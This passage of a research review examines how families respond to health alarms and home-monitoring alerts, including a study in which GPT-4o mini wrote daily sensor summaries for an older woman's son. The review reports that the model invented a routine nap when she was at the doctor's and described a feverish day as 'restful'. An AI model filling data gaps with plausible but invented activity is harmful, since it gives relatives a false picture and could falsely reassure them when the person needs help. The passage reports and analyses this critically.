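Parents of children with type 1 diabetes also answer alarms at night. A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and sounds an alarm when the level crosses a limit or is about to. A parent who doubts a low-glucose alarm can check it with a finger-prick blood test and, if the level is low, give the child something sugary.

Parents don't always respond to glucose alarms either. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies, cites an anonymous survey in which about 25% of parents and carers admitted not responding when alarms went off repeatedly. It also cites a finding that parents woke for 37% of night alarms. The 37% counts each alarm separately, although several can sound during one episode. In the same research, the children woke for 29% of alarms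 but 66% of episodes. These figures don't show that parents take glucose alarms less seriously than seizure alarms, for which attendance was 64%, because the studies used different devices and counted different things.

Parents may underestimate how often seizure alarms are true because, as van Westrhenen and colleagues note, they may label a true alarm false if they arrive after a short seizure has ended. For a family that hears about four true and 15 false alarms a month, about 21% of alarms are true. If the parents mislabeled half of the true ones, they would conclude that only about 10% were true, and more years with the device would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

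A blood test reduces this problem because glucose will often still be low when the parent reaches the bedroom. It can also reveal a common type of false alarm, in which a child lies on the sensor and the reading drops although blood glucose is normal. Parents can also test when there has been no alarm and learn something about missed lows, but they have no comparable test for a seizure that ended an hour ago.

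Some glucose alarms are still hard to judge. If a monitor predicts low glucose and the parent gives the child juice, a normal reading later could mean that the prediction was wrong or that the juice worked. The same problem arises when early treatment follows a sepsis alert. Testing also interrupts sleep, and Giza and colleagues list the need to test as a possible cause of alarm fatigue. A family could reduce the interruptions by testing after every alarm for the first few weeks and then only when something seems odd.

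Parents who can confirm alarms may still not trust the monitor. Some carers in the review set clock alarms to check their child's glucose even though the monitor was running. It is reasonable to predict that confirming alarms helps parents estimate their accuracy, but no study appears to have compared parents' estimates with and without confirmation.

Video is the closest substitute for a blood test when checking seizure alarms. A camera could save the minutes around each alarm for parents to watch in the morning, much as the trial's nurses did. Seizure alarms are frequent enough for this to work. Estimating a share of about 21% to within 6 percentage points takes roughly 180 confirmed alarms, and the family in the example would hear that many in about ten months. Reaching similar precision with the fall sensor described earlier would take 18 years in one person's home.

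Parents in the online survey liked the idea of marking alarms as right or wrong so that the device could adapt to their child. Video would make those marks more reliable. Without it, parents who arrived after a seizure had ended would mark some real seizures as false alarms, and the software could learn to ignore short seizures.

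## Smart-home alerts and AI summaries for families

Video can show a parent whether a seizure alarm was true, but nothing comparable exists for an alert that an older woman is spending less time in her kitchen. The simplest way to find out what it means is to ask her. *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* describes a system in which someone eventually asked the resident what an alert meant. The researchers installed it in the homes of 48 people aged 54 to 94 in the US Pacific Northwest, 44 of whom lived alone. All had at least two chronic conditions and an income at or below the federal poverty level. They were monitored for six months, except for one person monitored for five months and one for four.

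### From a change in routine to a phone call

Six sensors in each home, with hardware costing less than $400, tracked where the resident was and when. Software then compared recent behaviour with that person's usual routine, using fixed rules instead of machine learning. It could raise six types of alert, which concerned staying indoors, resting in the daytime, using the kitchen less, bathing less, sleeping restlessly and changing sleep times. One threshold was 48 hours without anyone using the door. Each alert then followed the same route:

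1. The resident received an email with a link to a short health survey.
2. If an hour passed without an answer, the resident received a text message.
3. If there was still no answer, a relative or friend whom the resident had named received an email and then a text.
4. If that person didn't answer either, a community health worker phoned the resident.
5. The health worker passed any health problem to a nurse.

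The system produced 4,719 alerts, and most went all the way to a health worker:

| Who answered | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Resident, after the email | 74 | 1.6% |
| Resident, after the text | 368 | 7.8% |
| Relative or friend, after the email | 112 | 2.4% |
| Relative or friend, after the text | 246 | 5.2% |
| Community health worker or nurse | 3,698 | 78.4% |

These figures add up to 4,498, which is 221 short of the total. Health workers answered exactly 221 alerts within an hour, so the 3,698 probably excludes those alerts, although the study says it includes them. If it does exclude them, someone answered every alert.

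Relatives and friends answered 358 of the 4,277 alerts that residents had left unanswered, or about 8%. This probably understates how often they reacted, because only filling in the survey counted as an answer. A daughter who read the email and rang her mother would count as not responding. Residents also had a reason to ignore the alerts, because ignoring them eventually brought a call from a health worker or nurse, which they valued more than any other part of the system.

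The process was too slow for emergencies, and the researchers told residents not to use it for them. Alerts went out only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays. If a resident last used her door at 6 p.m. on Thursday, the 48 hours would end on Saturday evening, but the first email would not go out until 9 a.m. on Monday, 87 hours after she used the door. Most health workers responded more than five hours after an alert.

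### Nobody counted the false alerts

Health workers and nurses contacted residents 1,060 times because of alerts, which led to 72 interventions. Most of these were listening or giving advice, such as to rest, drink more or take medication as prescribed. Nurses told residents to call their doctor the same day in six cases and to seek urgent care in four or five (the study gives both numbers). According to the researchers, 93% of the alerts required no action.

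An alert can be accurate even if nobody needs to act on it, so the 93% were not necessarily false. For example, a woman kept awake by a thunderstorm did have a restless night. The researchers did not count how many alerts misdescribed what had happened, so it is impossible to calculate the system's positive predictive value or tell whether residents trusted it too much.

Some alerts were unhelpful. One resident kept getting irrelevant alerts because the system didn't recognise an unusual routine, and another ignored alerts after deciding that the system had misread their movements. A third wanted the messages to a support person to stop: "I don't want to alarm her!"

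The alerts were also very frequent for something meant to signal a change, averaging nearly four a week per home. The software suppressed repeats of the same type within a week, which should have limited each home to about six alerts a week. On average, then, each type of alert went off in almost two weeks out of three. Alerts that frequent probably reflect normal variation rather than a departure from routine.

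At least one resident who had symptoms took the absence of alerts as a sign of good health, even though the researchers had explained that it didn't mean someone was well. On a weekend, an alert could also have been delayed until Monday.

Of the 63 people who agreed to take part, 14 withdrew before the sensors were installed and one withdrew afterwards. Seven gave up because, when they applied for free internet access, providers asked intrusive personal and financial questions. The researchers then began supplying mobile hotspots. Fear of scams was another barrier, and many residents answered calls only from numbers they knew. Others disliked the sensors' flashing lights or weren't sure whether a person or a machine was monitoring them.

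The 33 residents who rated the system gave it an average of 8.7 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. This score may reflect the phone calls more than the sensors, since regular calls from a nurse might have scored just as well on their own. The study had no comparison group that could rule this out.

### A morning summary written by AI

In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried sending relatives a daily account of an older person's life instead of separate alerts. They first showed sample summaries, based on a stranger's data, to 12 relatives and two older adults. The relatives liked the idea and mostly wanted more detail. They were wary of broad reassurances and checked the samples against what they knew of their own families. One said that so much morning activity would be unusual for her grandmother. Both older adults were happy to share everything,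 and one called herself "an open book".

The researchers then ran the system for three months with one family, a 51-year-old man and his 81-year-old mother, who lived alone with her dog. He lived 20 minutes away but seldom visited, and they usually spoke by phone once a week. She had 33 sensors in her apartment and wore a smartwatch. Each morning GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, turned the data into a short report. She had about an hour to delete sentences or block the whole report before it went to her son.

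Li and colleagues interviewed the two separately every week or two at first, and revised the instructions to the model after each round:

| Problem | Main change |
|---|---|
| The report described the kitchen at length and her outings hardly at all | Always mention leaving and returning home; compare readings with 30-day averages |
| It still missed regular dog walks | Give the model her daily routine |
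| It dwelt on rises in heart rate, which she feared would alarm her son | Don't present changes within the normal range as a concern |
| It reported a nap when she was at the doctor's | State whether the sensors support each routine activity |

She told the researchers that the first version "makes it look like I do absolutely nothing". When they reviewed several days with her, she found only one factual error. But many more sensors covered the kitchen than anything outside her home, and the report reflected that imbalance.

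The invented nap is more worrying. The researchers had given the model her routine so that it would stop leaving out things she did every day, and it then used the routine to fill a gap. Monitoring matters most to a family when the routine breaks down. If she had been lying on the bathroom floor that afternoon, a report of her usual nap would have reassured her son when she needed help.

A stronger model might not have fabricated the nap, but no model could have described walks that the sensors barely recorded or determined how she felt. The report used the word "restful" on a day when she had a fever and couldn't stop coughing. Her son learned of her illness from a message she added herself.

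### How the son used the reports

The son opened the report on 81 of the 90 days it was available. He mainly wanted to know that his mother was up and about, and he found her outings more informative than her movements indoors. He also followed her heart rate and asked her about some unusually low breathing rates that she hadn't noticed. When the report highlighted a heart rate of 54 at four in the morning, he assumed she was asleep and did nothing. He ignored the suggested topics of conversation and never used the system to send her a message.

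He mostly checked the reports against common sense and seldom asked his mother whether they were right. When she wrote to correct what the summary said about the nap, she added that it should perhaps just say she had woken up alive. He took this as a joke and wasn't bothered by the error. He noticed that the model's phrasing could sound alarming, but said "I'm kind of used to the way it talks now". Being used to the alarming phrases is good calibration if they mean nothing, but it could become alert fatigue if one of them ever signals a real problem.

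His use may have been starting to fall. He opened the report on 22 of 24 days in the second-to-last period and 18 of 23 in the last. The difference is small enough to be chance, but he had said he checked every day partly to give the researchers useful feedback, a reason he would not have outside a study. Both he and his mother asked to keep the reports when the research ended.

Because the study covered only one family, it shows that accurate sentences can add up to a misleading picture and that fixing one error can cause another, but not how often either happens or how many other sons would keep reading the reports. This family was also an easy case, because the mother was healthy and the two got on well. Nothing in the three months required the son to act quickly, so the study did not test whether he would go to her after a worrying report. The researchers also read each of the first 80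 reports before releasing it, so a commercial service without that check might let more errors through.

### Two surveys of intended use

*Adoption and Use of a Smart Home Connected Care System* (Pemberton, Carter and Mehandjiev, 2026) analyses an October 2021 survey of 91 people, most of them over 75, who had lived with a British monitoring system for about six months. Plug-in sensors detected movement, and an app notified a relative. The study tested four predictors of the intention to use such technology: ease of use, usefulness, social influence (whether people who matter to the respondent think they should use it) and facilitating conditions, such as Wi-Fi and help with setting up.

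Pemberton and colleagues conclude that ease of use and facilitating conditions predicted intention, while usefulness did not. This appears inconsistent with their own figures, in which usefulness has the largest coefficient (0.572) and the highest correlation with intention (0.766).

The significance values appear to be in the wrong rows. To test each coefficient, the researchers estimated it again in 5,000 random resamples of the data, and the average of those estimates should be close to the original. The average in the row for usefulness is 0.071, which fits the coefficient for ease of use. The average that fits usefulness, 0.561, is in the row for facilitating conditions. Matching the averages to the coefficients gives these results:

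| Predictor | Coefficient | Published p-value | p-value after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 0.075 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Usefulness | 0.572 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| Social influence | 0.089 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Facilitating conditions | 0.232 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |

Usefulness was probably the strongest predictor, and ease of use was not a significant one. Pemberton and colleagues argue that the usual measure of usefulness fails for older people because they value peace of mind more than efficiency. Many respondents did mention peace of mind, but the measure still seems to have worked.

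*Family Caregivers’ Acceptance of Using Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Technology* (Yee, 2023) reports a survey of 199 middle-aged family carers in Quebec about using AI to help care for older adults. Trust was one of nine predictors of their intention to use it, and social influence was the most important. Leaving out any one predictor changed most of the predicted intention scores by no more than 0.12 points. Trust was related to intention, but the predictions would have been almost as good without it because the other predictors contained much of the same information.

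A 2026 article in *BMC Geriatrics* appears to report the same survey. The summary on the GiveCare Wiki page *Family caregivers' acceptance of AI-enabled technologies for providing care to older adults* puts trust fourth, after social influence, ease of use and expected usefulness.

Social influence may have mattered less in the British survey because those respondents already had the system at home. The Quebec carers were considering a broad category of technology they might use one day, so they may have relied more on other people's opinions.

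Neither survey can predict who will respond to an alert. A family decides once whether to adopt a system, usually at a calm moment and often together. But a relative has to decide whether to respond each time she gets an alert, and her choice depends on the alert's content, where she is and what she already knows. The British respondents also didn't receive the notifications themselves.

Carers who are keen to adopt a system may also intend to check less, since that is part of its appeal. One British respondent reported "Less calls from relatives checking on me" because the app showed movement. That system notifies relatives when it detects movement, so a failed sensor would make it seem that something was wrong with the person. Carers in the Minnesota dementia trial had the opposite problem, because they could not tell a broken system from one that had nothing to report.

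Favourable attitudes often don't lead to use. *Acceptance of AI-based assistive technologies for autonomy support among older adults*, a review of 29 studies, found that older people generally viewed these technologies favourably if they seemed useful and easy to use, but that few used them.

### Older people who avoid setting off alerts

The person being monitored can affect which alerts the family receives. Clara Berridge of the University of Washington found that some older adults changed their routines to avoid sending their relatives false alerts, according to LeadingAge's *Possibilities and Pitfalls of AI Monitoring Technologies*. Some avoided sleeping in a recliner, and others hurried in the bathroom, which could cause a fall.

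When people avoid setting off a sensor, it can look better while they become less safe. The fall sensor in the earlier example gives 4.5 true alerts and 19.9 false ones in 1,000 days. Suppose the man it monitors learns what sets it off and prevents half of the false alerts, but hurrying raises his falls from 5 to 6. The sensor then gives 5.4 true alerts and 9.9 false ones, so its predictive value rises from 18% to 35%. His daughter would have good reason to trust each alert almost twice as much, although the sensor is no better and her father falls more often.

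Avoiding alerts can also hide illness. If a man shortens his bathroom visits to prevent an alert, his family loses a possible sign of infection.

The mother in the study by Li and colleagues edited the reports instead of changing her behaviour. She deleted ten sentences on three days, including one about a rise in her heart rate, which fitted her wish not to worry her son. During an interview, he realised that he couldn't tell whether a report lacked detail because she had removed it. He said he wouldn't mind. But a relative in his position can't judge the system's accuracy from the reports alone, because the parent has removed some of the information.

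Parents may prefer this kind of quiet control to an argument. LeadingAge reports that in another of Berridge's studies, adult children were more willing than their mothers to accept remote monitoring.

### Continued use and calibration

Sensors can keep running long after people stop paying attention to them. In the low-income homes, 48 of the 49 households with sensors kept them for at least four months, but residents had to do little to keep them working and answered only 9% of the alerts. The British trial had 393 participants, but many didn't answer the survey, and those who had lost interest may be among them.

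*Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025) reviewed the evidence from England and found no council that had demonstrated sustained, large-scale use after a pilot. Yet one of the three councils it then studied had run a sensor service for several years, with more than 600 devices in use at any one time. Some councils may be using sensors for longer than the published evidence shows. The review also found little evidence on how people respond to the information on the systems' dashboards.

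None of these studies tested a feature designed to calibrate trust. Li and colleagues came closest, because their reports named the sensor behind a statement, showed 30-day averages and eventually used more cautious wording when the sensor data didn't support a reported activity. The older adults who responded to stories about the robot Rosey preferred sensor readings to confidence figures in emergencies. But Li and colleagues changed several things at once and did not measure whether the son believed cautious statements less than firm ones, or false statements less than true ones.

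They could have measured this by using the cautious wording on randomly chosen days, asking the son how likely he thought each statement was, and asking his mother which ones were true. Ninety reports with ten statements each would give 900 judgements from one family. Most would concern routine activities, such as napping or using the kitchen, rather than emergencies, but they would show whether the wording helped him tell true statements from false ones.
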